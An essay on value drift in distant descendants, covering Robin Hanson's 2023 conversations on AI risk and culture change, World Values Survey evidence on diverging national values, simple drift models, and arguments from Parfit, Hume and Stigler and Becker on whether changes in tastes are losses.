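# Value drift in distant descendants: how much change in tastes and culture should count as a loss

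## What is value drift, and why ask about distant descendants?

Value drift is change over time in what a person, a society or a lineage cares about, whether or not reasons led to it. A woman who spends her evenings on politics at twenty and on her garden at fifty has drifted in this sense. So has a country whose people once arranged their children's marriages and now find the idea shocking. The definition is neutral, even though the word "drift" suggests a loss of control. It covers moral progress, moral decline, and a great deal of change that is neither.

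Most people encounter value drift between parents and children, whose differences are fairly small and who can argue about them. Drift is a harder problem with distant descendants, because small changes add up over hundreds of generations and nobody alive now can argue with someone born in ten thousand years. If civilisation lasts that long, most of the people who ever live may be born in those later ages, and their music, manners, family life and moral codes may be strange to anyone living today. The problem is to decide which changes would be losses, how large the losses would be, and by whose standards.

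### The basic terms

A value, in the broad sense relevant here, is anything a person cares about and treats as a reason to act. Someone who values honesty hands back extra change at the till even when nobody would notice. A taste is a disposition to enjoy some things more than others, such as coffee over tea. A taste can change without a change in values. For example, a man who stops liking coffee after an illness does not usually think he has changed his mind about anything. Culture is the practices, beliefs and attitudes that people learn from one another and pass on, from what a family cooks at New Year to how a town buries its dead.

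People hold a terminal value for its own sake and an instrumental value because it leads to something else. A commuter wants the train to run on time so that she can get home to her children. The punctual train has instrumental value, while time with her children has terminal value, or something close to it. This matters for drift because instrumental values ought to change when circumstances do. If she moves next door to her office, she will stop caring about trains without losing anything she valued for its own sake. But it is hard to tell terminal from instrumental values, even in one's own case. A woman who took up running to lose weight may find after ten years that she would keep running even if it had no effect on her weight.

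Reflective endorsement is approval that would survive full information and careful thought. A smoker who knows what smoking does to his lungs can want a cigarette and wish he didn't. His craving lacks reflective endorsement, though his affection for his brother probably has it. The same test applies to changes in values. Someone who grew up despising a neighbouring people, but lost that contempt after getting to know some of them, would very likely approve of the change on reflection. Nobody has full information, so the test is hypothetical, and honest people can disagree about its result.

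### Three questions that often run together

People arguing about value drift can easily confuse three questions: whether values will change, whether the change is a loss, and whether anyone should try to prevent it. For example, when a couple emigrates, their grandchildren might grow up speaking only the language of the new country. Whether that will happen is a separate question from whether it would be a loss, and from whether the family should pay for Saturday language classes to prevent it.

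Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Families have always lost languages, which is evidence that this family will lose one too, but not that the loss is small. Even a real loss doesn't oblige anyone to act, because the Saturday classes might fail, or might take more from the children than the language would give them. People also disagree about whether deliberate efforts work over long periods. The discussion of *Can we influence the values of our descendants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, centers on studies that looked for lasting effects of past culture on later societies and found no strong ones. A commenter named Rose points out that the studies measured rather narrow features of the past and the present. Another participant takes this point seriously and adds that Christmas has clearly been passed down through many generations.

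Preventing value drift across a whole civilisation could require great sacrifices. The surest method would be lock-in, which means fixing a set of values so that later generations cannot change them. Lock-in would preserve a generation's mistakes along with whatever it got right. So a person can expect enormous drift, think much of it will be a loss, and still oppose any attempt to stop it.

### The conversations of 2023

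The question took its present form in the spring of 2023, when Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, recorded a series of conversations about the risks of artificial intelligence. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), Hanson writes that he began them after hearing a rumour about an exercise in which the researchers Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock had subject experts and people with strong forecasting records discuss four large dangers. AI was reportedly the only danger on which long discussion had failed to close the gap between the groups. In Hanson's own experience, the two sides talked past each other, so he invited people to talk to him instead. He lists fourteen conversations, of which the three with Katja Grace, Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Aaronson bear most directly on value drift.

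All three talks were recorded. In *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, Aaronson introduced his as an hour-long podcast that was Hanson's idea. The most convenient written guide is *Tales from the Drift Wars*, in which the game designer Frank Lantz retells the three talks as dialogue. Lantz warns that he edited, compressed and paraphrased, so his version is not a transcript.

Hanson (2023) set out his opening position that April in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, which makes three assumptions: humans are very plastic culturally; cultures have changed greatly over the last hundred thousand years, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change; and those rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. On these assumptions, people's descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour, with or without AI. Researchers call an AI system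 "aligned" when its goals are the ones its makers would want it to have. Hanson applied the term to humanity, writing that "our default future was never going to be aligned." He concluded that much fear of AI is fear of future change that AI has made vivid.

The fiftyfold acceleration is the boldest assumption, but it affects only the timing. Someone who rejects it can still accept that cultures are plastic and have changed greatly, and can expect the same strange descendants later. The argument does not show whether the strangeness is bad. Hanson added that most people have always feared change and would probably have voted against most of the changes in history. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether they would have been wrong to do so.

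Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, started from the question of loss. In Lantz's account, she thinks it would be bad if most of the long-run future went to value systems that produce nothing she thinks good. Descendants could still have different tastes from hers. She enjoys broccoli but would not mind coming to enjoy other foods instead, as long as she still had food she liked. Her view also allows that some small departures from present values would not be disasters. In an interview that June, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she discussed the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that someone who wrote down human values but forgot boredom might get a future in which one pleasant thing repeats forever. Grace found it debatable whether that would be so terrible. She also doubted that forgetting boredom is a small error, and compared it to making a human face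 without a nose. She was talking about how machines might learn human values, but the comparison is useful for descendants too. Just as a subtly different face is still a face, values subtly different from ours may still be human values.

Hanson replied that human values have always changed, on gender, family, work, religion and nearly everything else. Grace suggested that the changes might be mostly in instrumental values, with a steadier core, such as caring about the experience of happiness. Hanson doubted that the ancients cared much about happiness by modern standards, or that anyone can identify the core. He asked whether people want profit so that others will like them, or want to be liked so that they can profit. According to Lantz, Grace agreed that people often cannot say which. But she still thought that a world where nothing happened except that a number in a ledger got bigger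 would lack whatever she cares about.

That seems a fair reply, because people can recognise a plain case of loss without being able to define what was lost. But the ledger world is an easy case. Our likelier descendants are harder to judge, because they would laugh, love and compete in ways that Grace might or might not recognise. Hanson pressed her on this point, asking whether a person who loves a song should mind losing the song, its genre, or only music as a whole.

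Mowshowitz, a writer, introduced the idea of reflective endorsement. He supposed that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian brought to the present would get over the shock and find a great deal of good in it. Hanson usefully asked him to separate gains in power from changes in attitude, since a visitor could admire long lives and warm houses without approving of modern morals. Mowshowitz expected a mixed first reaction to those morals but thought that most people of the past would, on reflection, endorse most modern values, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson answered that they would deplore the neglect of their gods, disrespect for elders and lineage, self-indulgence, promiscuity, and the placing of romance before duty to family. Mowshowitz thought that many of the old attitudes had been means to practical ends, so that a man who worshipped Apollo for practical benefits, for example,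 would stop once he learned that there were none.

Neither of them could ask the Greek. Lantz has Hanson object that people did not see many of their attitudes to marriage, war and death as practical, so the Apollo argument does not apply to those attitudes. It is also unclear how much reflection can change the man before his verdict is no longer his own. In his synthesis, Hanson also thinks reason has had only a modest influence on how values changed in the past. If he is right, any match between the values people drifted into and the values they would endorse on reflection is partly luck.

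For Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, the speed of change mattered most. In Lantz's version, he suggests that people can accept each generation changing by one per cent, even if this eventually leads to a very different future, but would find an abrupt replacement far more alarming. Distant descendants are a special case because these small changes accumulate. Values can't really be measured in percentages, but suppose that each generation kept 99 per cent of what the previous one cared about, and that nothing lost ever came back. After a hundred generations, roughly the distance from Plato to the present, a little over a third would remain. After five hundred, less than one per cent would. No parent along the way would have seen anything alarming. It is less clear whether that should comfort the first generation, because gradual loss can add up to as much as sudden loss.

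Aaronson also imagined Plato in the modern world, bewildered at first but perhaps at home after ten years. Hanson similarly thought that people might come to approve of most strange futures if they had time to adapt. But people can get used to something, such as a bad smell or a bad government, without endorsing it on reflection.

Hanson argued that stopping large changes in values would take some form of global control. He feared that a civilisation able to exert it would never leave the solar system and would slowly decay, and he preferred descendants who spread across the galaxies, however weird he might find them. His emphasis has since changed. In 2024, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he described how the winners of fights over values tell everyone why they should be happy with the outcome, and asked, "how much can we trust that?" By the time of his interview with Ivan,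 in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he saw cultural drift as a threat to civilisation. He uses the term for cultural change that selection no longer keeps in line with what helps a culture survive.

Lantz objected to how Hanson had framed the talks. He wrote that people who fear AI mostly fear catastrophes, states in which a civilisation gets stuck and cannot get out: "They are rocks in front of our canoe, not distant shores." This counts against the claim that fear of AI is mostly fear of the future, since a person can dread extermination without minding much if their descendants are strange. But it doesn't settle how much change in distant descendants should count as a loss. Hanson attributed the continuing disagreement largely to partiality, or favouring "us" over "them", but people who draw the line between the two in the same place can still disagree about what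 counts as a loss.

People have given three main answers to the question of when value drift counts as a loss. One is that all large drift is a loss, because anyone who values something has reason to want it to last. Another, which resembles Mowshowitz's argument about slavery, is that drift is a loss only if it would be rejected on reflection. The most permissive is that drift is no loss if the descendants flourish. Barnett comes close to this view in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he finds value in satisfying the preferences of successors, human or artificial, even when he strongly disagrees with their values.

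## How far have values changed, and what drives the change?

These answers lead to different verdicts only if values change a lot. If people in ten thousand years care about roughly the same things as people do now, there will be little drift to judge.

### The historical record

Hanson thinks history shows very large changes in values. He points to the lost regard for gods, elders, lineage and family duty and, in Lantz's retelling, says many ancients would also dislike how modern societies command and destroy nature. He also argues that the move from foraging to farming favoured hierarchy and obedience, and that wealth has relaxed that pressure over the last few centuries, so people have partly returned to forager values. They still take orders at work as farmers would, but outside work their travel, art and freer sex lives are more like those of foragers. If he is right, adding up every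 change overstates how far people have ended up from where they began, because some changes reversed earlier ones.

Grace suspected that human biology keeps people near the steadier core she had suggested, such as enjoying one's life. A list of things that changed can't show how much stayed the same, and the list of constants is also long: parents love their children, people like good food and good company, and hardly anyone enjoys humiliation. Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine with a civilisation that filled the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC, although they are not his own. But "enjoying one's life" is general enough to describe both a Roman who enjoyed watching men kill each other in an arena and a man who enjoys his garden. Part of this dispute is about how generally to describe a value, and neither side has a unit for measuring how far values have changed.

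### What surveys have measured

Surveys provide a unit for measuring changes in values, though only for recent decades. Since 1981 the World Values Survey has asked people around the world many of the same questions. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries that had each taken part more than once by 2022. They used the 40 questions about values that appeared in every round, such as whether divorce is justifiable, and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. For each round they averaged each country's answers, then calculated the standard deviation of those averages to measure how much the countries differed.

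Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The trend was typically modest but very large on some questions about individual freedom. Between the first round and the last, the spread between countries grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent on euthanasia, and 42 per cent on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. When each country was first surveyed, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as important. In the latest figures, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did.

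Many modernisation theorists had expected the opposite, with trade and technology making the rest of the world more like the Western democracies. Countries within the same region did become more alike. The statistical link between how close countries are to each other and how similar their values are roughly doubled in strength over the period.

Few countries took part in the early rounds, so the divergence might partly reflect which countries joined later. Jackson and Medvedev checked this by looking only at the 18 countries with at least five rounds of data, and found the same trend. They also found that the divergence has slowed. A larger problem for studying value drift is that their measure shows only how far countries have moved from one another. If every country had moved the same distance in the same direction, the differences between them would not have changed.

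The Australian figures show that a value can lose half its supporters in forty years, which is less than two generations. Nobody can project such a trend very far, though, because a share that has fallen from 39 per cent to 18 cannot fall by another 21 points.

### Argument, circumstances, selection and chance

Argument is the most flattering possible cause of a change in values, because it suggests that people had good reasons for the change. Hanson gives reason only a modest role and, in Lantz's version, says that attitudes mostly follow changes in the world. Mowshowitz objected that argument did move him. Even a single case can be hard to judge. Suppose a couple on a farm prize obedience because they need their children's labour. Their granddaughter lives in a city, wants her own children to go to university, and reads a book about gentler parenting. She may credit the book for her views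 on parenting, but she might never have read it if she had lived on the farm.

New circumstances probably explain more of the change in values. Ben Garfinkel argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that shifts in values largely followed shifts in technology. For example, he doesn't think people took up farming because they had become less egalitarian or fonder of slavery. He guesses that if technology and economies had stood still, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much as it did from the average society of 10,000 BC. This is an intuition, and it would be hard to test.

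The political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed that as people become more prosperous, they care less about obeying the group and more about expressing themselves. Jackson and Medvedev found that this fits some regions much better than others. In both Canada and Hong Kong, income per person was about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 by 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. Hong Kong had also passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997, which may have affected its people's values. Still, the comparison suggests that the same rise in income can have different effects in different places.

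Cultures also compete. In Hanson's account, they spread by lasting, growing and attracting imitators, so values that help with any of these become more common whether or not anybody finds them convincing. Selection acts only on differences that affect survival or numbers. Hanson told Ivan that fans of Harry Potter and fans of *The Lord of the Rings* live much the same lives, so selection doesn't act on that difference. The difference would matter a great deal if all the Harry Potter fans decided to be celibate.

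The remaining cause is chance. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson said that cultures can change because they follow a programme that evolved long ago, because selection favours some cultures over others, or for some other reason. He called the last kind of change drift. Such accidents can last. A commenter on Garfinkel's post mentioned vegetarianism, which has been much more common in India than in southern China for centuries, despite fairly similar crops and climate. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can be important and persistent. He still thinks technology and economics matter more over very long periods, though he allows that chance could matter more if selection became much weaker.

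### A small model of chance

How far a value drifts by chance depends heavily on whether anything limits the drift, as a simple model with invented numbers illustrates. The model tracks one value, such as how much a society prizes obedience, as a position on a line, starting at zero. In each generation, the value moves up or down by a random step with a standard deviation of 1. The steps partly cancel out, so if nothing limits the drift, the standard deviation of the value's position grows with the square root of the number of generations. It reaches 10 after 100 generations and 100 after 10,000, and it has no upper limit.

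Now suppose that each generation also pulls the value 10 per cent of the way back towards a fixed point. The variance, which is the square of the spread, now changes by a simple rule:

new variance = 0.81 × old variance + 1

The 0.81 is 0.9 squared, because the pull leaves 90 per cent of the distance. The variance levels off at 1 ÷ 0.19, or about 5.3, so the spread, which is its square root, stays within about 2.3 however many generations pass. Even a pull of 1 per cent would hold the spread to about 7.

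Over a short period, these two versions of the model give almost the same results. After two generations, the spread is 1.41 without the pull and 1.35 with it, so we cannot tell from forty years of surveys which version is closer to the truth. Nor can we tell from the slowdown that Jackson and Medvedev found, because the spread grows ever more slowly in both versions.

Researchers disagree about what, if anything, pulls societies towards certain values. Grace suggests human biology. Garfinkel agrees that biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, even if it sets no hard limits. Hanson answers that people are highly malleable, and he considers the variety of human societies the main lesson of anthropology. Another possible cause is the way people copy one another. Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution, distinguishes selection, in which some versions of a practice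 spread at the expense of others, from a process in which individuals change what they learn in consistent directions. For example, if most people who learn a long, complicated ritual pass on a slightly shorter one, the ritual will get shorter even if nobody prefers short rituals. Mesoudi thinks that both processes occur and that their importance varies across different parts of culture.

Aaronson's reason to expect some convergence is that people still read Plato's dialogues and find the questions relevant after about 2,400 years. Hanson suggested that values might converge from many starting points in some respects and wander at random in others. That seems more plausible than a single answer for all values, and it fits the surveys reasonably well. In the surveys, values converge within regions and diverge between them, which is roughly what one would expect if different regions had different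 fixed points.

A pull toward a fixed point would not necessarily be comforting, though. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson suggests that people may be reverting to a human nature that culture had trained them out of, with traits such as laziness, selfishness and living for the present. The fixed point might also move. If new technology shifted it by half a unit per generation, the value in the model would end up about five units behind, moving just as far as the point each generation.

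### Hanson's cultural drift thesis

Cultural drift, as Hanson uses the term, is narrower than value drift, and he blames modern conditions for it. His argument depends on a distinction between what individuals can vary and what a whole group must share. For example, an employee acting alone can change how she writes her emails but not the company's rules on paperwork. Hanson says most innovation in industry comes from good companies replacing bad ones, and he thinks deep cultural norms, such as those on marriage and parenting, also improve mainly when some cultures thrive and others fail.

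He then compares the world of 1700 with today's. In 1700 there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with perhaps a thousand people. Nation states then merged them, often by force, into one or two hundred national cultures, and over the last century the world's elites have formed something close to a single culture.

Selection among cultures has also weakened. War, famine and disease could quickly destroy a village that adopted harmful customs, but modern nations are rich, healthy and mostly at peace. The main selective force left is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have its full effect.

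Meanwhile, cultures have more to adapt to. The world economy used to double about every thousand years and now doubles in less than twenty. Cultures also change faster from within. Peasants mostly tried to do what their parents had done, but since about 1900 artists, activists and youth movements have set out to change their cultures. Hanson thinks these groups seldom choose their causes by asking what would help a society last.

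The random-walk model shows why the number of cultures can matter. Without a pull toward any particular values, a single culture has about an 8 per cent chance of being within one unit of its starting point after 100 generations. Out of 100,000 independent cultures, about 8,000 would be that close. If cultures near the starting point do well, those 8,000 can grow and replace the others, but if the world has only one culture and it drifts away, there is no other culture to replace it.

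Hanson sees falling birth rates as the clearest sign that this has already gone wrong. He expects population to peak and decline, innovation to stall, and small, very fertile religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) to take over within a few centuries. There are now about 400,000 Amish, and Hanson says their numbers double every twenty years. At that rate there would be about 400 million of them in two centuries and eight billion in just under three, but only if nothing interrupts some fourteen doublings.

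### Objections to the thesis

Much of the argument rests on analogies with species and companies, and Hanson is vague about how strong they are. When Ivan asked how much more selection between species matters than selection within them, Hanson said the difference was substantial but that he would have to go back to the papers. Ivan also doubted that cultural variety has fallen that much, since religious and conservative people still have more children than others. Hanson answered that even ten cultures would be very few compared with hundreds of thousands.

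The survey evidence fits his view less well. The questions on which countries have moved furthest apart include divorce, abortion and obedience in children. These are close to the deep norms he has in mind, yet he says the variety people now celebrate is shallow, a matter of food, clothes and holidays. He could reply that the surveys cover whole populations, while the single culture he describes belongs to elites, and that they began long after the villages had merged. These points are fair, but they leave him with a weaker claim than a world monoculture.

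*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks who should see cultural drift as a problem. It argues that if the Amish replace modern liberal societies, selection is working as it should, and the change is a loss only by the standards of the culture that dies out. Hanson accepted most of this in the comments. He replied that people value things about their culture that a very different one would discard, and that Romans who liked Rome should have wanted to prevent its fall. He saw the outside view as a way to show them the threat. His thesis is therefore a warning to people who already value things like open inquiry, and gives the Amish no reason to worry.

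Ivan raised two further doubts. The first was that fertile religious groups constantly lose members to the secular world, so they could keep supplying it with people indefinitely. Hanson replied that a large, rich civilisation attracts these recruits, and that once it shrank they would have nothing comparable to join. The second doubt was about innovation. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after the interview, Ivan notes that Hanson relies on economic models in which new ideas depend on population, and that the economist Charles Jones says his own results are not a forecast. The cultural evolution researchers Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson think universities and other institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson responded that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

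Hanson grants that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but he doubted it would arrive in the next 50 to 100 years. Ivan thought this too pessimistic given recent progress, and that seems right. An earlier arrival would weaken the forecast of decline, although AI alone would not bring cultures back into line with what helps them last.

### Would competition keep values recognisable?

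If weak selection is the problem, stronger competition might fix it, but it might also destroy what people hoped to keep. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that evolution could keep producing more capable beings while eliminating everything people care about. He imagined uploads, human minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. In one scenario, uploads that only work outcompete those that spend time on friendship, hobbies and fun. In another, minds hand over more and more of their functions to efficient specialised modules, until no conscious person is left.

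Bostrom argued that many pleasures may have survived because they were useful. Humour, music and dancing, for example, could have helped people show off their health and intelligence to mates and allies. If future beings can prove their abilities with less effort, selection will no longer favour these displays. He presented both scenarios as possibilities, and thought that preventing them might take global coordination strong enough to control evolution, which is close to the global control that Hanson fears.

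Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made the opposite case in a talk about a world of many competing AIs (*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, 2025). He starts from the fact that fierce competition produced human beings. Plankton compete intensely in fairly uniform water, yet no single species has taken over, partly because when one becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it. Millidge argues that competition also produces cooperation, because a group that works together can beat individuals who fight alone. Affection helps partners stick together, anger leads people to punish cheats, and curiosity leads to useful discoveries. He expects other competing minds to develop something similar. He worries more about slack, meaning freedom from competitive pressure, because most random changes lead away from anything people value.

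Millidge lists conditions for this. The competitors need roughly equal power, something to gain from cooperating, memories of how others have behaved, and ways to communicate. Cheating also has to be possible, since many human values exist to prevent it. And the competitors can't be clever enough to work out the best moment to betray each other in every case, because a rule like "don't steal" is useful mainly to minds that can't. Millidge admits that advanced AIs might fail several of these conditions, because they might merge, read one another's thoughts, or become too unequal in power.

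Commenters on Millidge's talk pressed him on what counts as recognisable. One thought that evolution could have given tool-using social animals instincts as different from human ones as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another distinguished caring about a friend for her own sake from acting like a friend because it is useful. A purely strategic partner would turn on his allies as soon as cooperation stopped benefiting him, and the commenter didn't consider the arrangement real friendship even while it lasted. This distinction between terminal and instrumental value is the most serious problem for Millidge's argument, because competition gives beings a reason to cooperate but doesn't guarantee that they will care about one another.

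A defender of the talk conceded in a reply that competition does not always produce goodness, and claimed only that it can and that it did in human evolution. Bostrom could accept that. They disagree about whether the conditions that made affection useful to human ancestors will still hold for our distant descendants, and neither the historical record nor the surveys can settle that.

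## When tastes change, have values changed?

In Lantz's retelling, Grace separates what a person enjoys at a given moment from what that person wants the world to be like. Some of the change that historians and surveys record may be only change in taste, like Grace no longer liking broccoli but still having other food she likes. If all drift were like this, nobody would have much reason to mind it.

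### Wishes that lapse

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a way to distinguish changes in taste from changes in values. Someone may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still feels like it then. If she is cold and sleepy by moonrise and stays indoors, nothing has gone wrong. Her preference was conditional, which means it applied only while she still had it. Parfit thinks many desires are like this when people expect to be pleased if they get the thing and upset if they don't, because they will feel neither once the desire has gone.

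Other desires are unconditional. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions, and by the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed. He knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will fade, but he wants her to succeed even if he has stopped thinking about her by then. Wishes about what happens after one's death are the clearest case. If someone expects no afterlife and wants Venice to survive him, his desire cannot be conditional on his still caring after he dies.

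One test this suggests is whether you would mind losing something if you had also stopped wanting it. Parfit would mind losing Venice, while Grace would not mind losing broccoli. She would presumably mind having no food she enjoys, since a life without pleasure in eating would be poorer even if she never missed it.

A conditional preference is not the same as an instrumental value. Grace enjoys broccoli for its own sake, but she doesn't mind if she stops liking it. A heavy drinker may ask his wife to keep the car keys hidden even if he later begs for them. He wants this only to avoid a crash, but he doesn't want her to give in when he changes his mind.

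The test shows what a person would mind now, but not that anyone will later have a reason to act. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later came to prefer another career. He then lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered any less. He thinks few people would believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems. Whether one generation's wishes should matter at all to another is a further and harder question.

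Parfit also distinguishes merely losing a desire, as he did with poetry, from changing one's mind about what is worth wanting. In an example he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a young man values sex, spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If he regards these as tastes, he should prepare for the later ones. If he thinks the later values are worthless, he has no reason to prepare for them. Parfit argues that people must give priority to the values they now accept. If someone could predict a particular change of mind and thought it would make him wiser, he would in effect have changed his mind already.

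Some changes of mind are for the worse, and the person may not notice. Parfit mentions poets who choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected works.

### Manners and morals

A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The philosopher David Enoch borrows this joke from Christine Korsgaard in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics* and points out that similar jokes don't always work. The child's mistake is to imagine liking spinach and still finding it disgusting. But if a woman says she is glad she wasn't brought up to approve of slavery, because slavery is wrong, her reason makes sense and isn't funny.

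David Hume drew a similar line for literature in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He thought some differences in taste were nobody's fault. Some come from temperament, so that a man's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Others come from custom. Hume's readers needed some effort to accept ancient princesses who fetched water and kings who cooked their own dinners, but he thought a reader who was shocked by such things was being over-delicate, like someone who throws out an ancestor's portrait because of the ruff.

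Hume was much stricter about morality. He counted it as a real flaw in a poem when the poet described vicious conduct without condemning it, and he found such flaws even in Homer. He could excuse the poet because of the age he lived in, but he couldn't enjoy the work. Mistaken beliefs, including all of pagan theology, bothered him less, unless religion had turned into bigotry or superstition.

This is a sensible first way to sort the changes in distant descendants. Hume would presumably have accepted their clothes but objected to their cruelties. But the sorting depends on the moral standard of whoever does it. Hume considered the worship of Apollo a mistaken opinion, while many of the ancients on Hanson's list would have called neglecting Apollo a crime. Hume wrote that a man who is confident of his moral standard is right to guard it, but that doesn't much help someone who is unsure of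 his standard.

Hume did not think that every difference in taste was harmless. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste the same barrel of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong. So a change in taste can be a loss of the ability to notice what is there. If people could no longer hear when a singer was out of tune, they would have lost something, even if they were as kind as ever.

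A wine taster's judgment can be checked by looking in the barrel, but for art Hume relied on the joint verdict of good critics and on which works last. His own examples show how uncertain those tests are. He thought it absurd to rank John Bunyan as equal to Joseph Addison, but Bunyan probably has more readers today.

Parfit's wish that Venice survive also fits awkwardly into Hume's scheme. He wants the city to last even if he stops caring about it, so the wish isn't a passing taste, but it isn't obviously a moral demand either. People may want other beautiful things, such as music, to last in the same way.

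### Music capital

Hume noticed that practice improves taste. The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) built a similar observation into a theory that tastes are stable over time and much alike from person to person. The title of their paper, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, means that there is no disputing about tastes. They took this in an unusual sense, to mean that people don't argue over tastes for the same reason that they don't argue over the Rocky Mountains, which are also stable and the same for everyone. They thought that when behaviour changes, economists should look for changes in prices and incomes, including hidden ones.

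Music was one of their main examples. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that the man's taste stays the same while his skill grows. On their account, what he wants is music appreciation, which he has to produce for himself out of listening time and "music capital", the skill and training that help him appreciate music:

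appreciation now = f(listening time now, music capital now)

music capital now = h(appreciation in earlier periods, education)

More time and more capital both increase appreciation, and capital also makes each extra hour more rewarding. His preferences between music appreciation and everything else never change. What changes is how much appreciation costs him. No shop sells it, so Stigler and Becker work out a "shadow price" from the value of his time:

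price of one more unit = hourly wage ÷ appreciation from one more hour − value of listening time saved later

The last term is there because listening today builds capital that makes later listening more productive.

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the last term. A beginner gets one unit of appreciation from each hour of music and listens for ten hours a month. Years later she gets two units from each hour, so a unit takes her half an hour. If she now wants 30 units a month, she will listen for 15 hours, and her friends will say she has fallen in love with music. If she wants only 15 units, she will listen for seven and a half hours, and they may say she is losing interest. In both cases she gets more appreciation from music than she used to, and her underlying preferences are the same.

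In this model, older people are slower to take up new ways because they have invested more in the old ones and have fewer years left to benefit from a new investment, even if the young are no more open-minded. Heroin works in the opposite direction from music, because using it reduces the capacity for euphoria, so a user may take more and more while getting less and less out of it. Stigler and Becker also treat fashion as a changing means to social distinction, which people want throughout.

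If so, much apparent value drift would not be a change in values. If a grandmother loves string quartets and her grandson loves music that sounds like noise to her, they may simply have spent their listening hours on different kinds of music. Anyone who has slowly learned to follow jazz will find this plausible. But stable tastes do not rule out loss. Music capital is lost when the person who built it up dies. If nobody teaches the grandson to listen to any kind of music, appreciating it will take him more time and effort and he will probably appreciate it less, which will leave him worse off by the standard of a taste he shares with his grandmother.

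### Why the model is hard to refute

Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof", and thought economists should judge it by its usefulness. They even called it trivial, because it only asks economists to apply their standard logic as widely as possible. Some of its predictions can fail, such as the prediction that a higher price should greatly reduce addicts' use of beneficial goods like music but have little effect on their use of harmful ones. If it did fail, however, an economist could change the assumptions about how capital builds up and still assume that tastes are stable.

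Callahan (2001) is startled by Stigler and Becker's view that tastes stay fixed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, which borrows their title, he writes that if he liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year, he would say his tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker could reply that he has built up some vanilla capital, and no record of what he ate could prove them wrong. Experiments face the same difficulty. *"Good and Bad" (not "Good or Bad")* (2016), a review of the economist Albert Hirschman's ideas, reports experimental evidence that preferences change under reflection. A defender of fixed tastes could say that reflection had only given people new information about how to satisfy the tastes they already had.

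The method also extends beyond music and ice cream to virtue, which Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, models as a form of human capital, a tool for getting what one wants. Cserne, writing about law and economics, accepts that economists can honestly describe all tastes and values as preferences and costs, but doubts that this is a good way to understand value judgements.

The doubt seems justified. A man who comes to see that slavery is wrong thinks he used to be mistaken, and describing him as better equipped to satisfy his old preferences leaves out that judgment.

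Bradley (2009) distinguishes the alternatives more finely in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*. In one model, preferences change only because people get new information. In another, their prior beliefs can change too. The most general model also lets their fundamental desires change. Someone who decides not to eat a mushroom after reading that it is poisonous fits the first model. Explaining why someone who knows the same facts as before no longer cares whether Venice survives seems to require the most general one.

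### New values or old ones discovered

Hanson has defended something close to the economists' view. In *Aspiration*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, he and the philosopher Agnes Callard discuss whether learning to love something adds a new terminal value or reveals an old one. Callard thinks people can work at acquiring a value, for instance by trying to hear what is good in classical music. Hanson describes a man who believes he dislikes mushrooms, but enjoys a lasagne with a few in it, then a mushroom sauce, and finally a plate of mushrooms. The man may only have learned that he would have liked them all along.

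Callard replied that it is trivially true that people always had the potential to do whatever they end up doing. A student who learns a geometry theorem was always capable of accepting it, but she still had to learn it. Hanson wasn't convinced that the difference between having the capacity and doing the learning mattered much to how anyone should live.

Whether a change in tastes counts as a change in values matters more for distant descendants. People can learn to love an enormous range of things, so if everything they could learn to love already counts as one of their values, hardly any future will count as drift. Defining values this broadly would change how people use the word without giving anyone a reason to stop worrying.

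### Which values are terminal?

Hanson also asked Callard whether people's values might be like the interior of Jupiter, which is real but very hard to see. He argues that conscious thought is a small part of what the brain does, and that it evolved largely so that people could explain themselves and answer accusations. A person accused of hitting someone needs a presentable account of why he did it, which may be far from complete. That would help explain why, as Grace agreed, people often cannot say which of their aims are fundamental.

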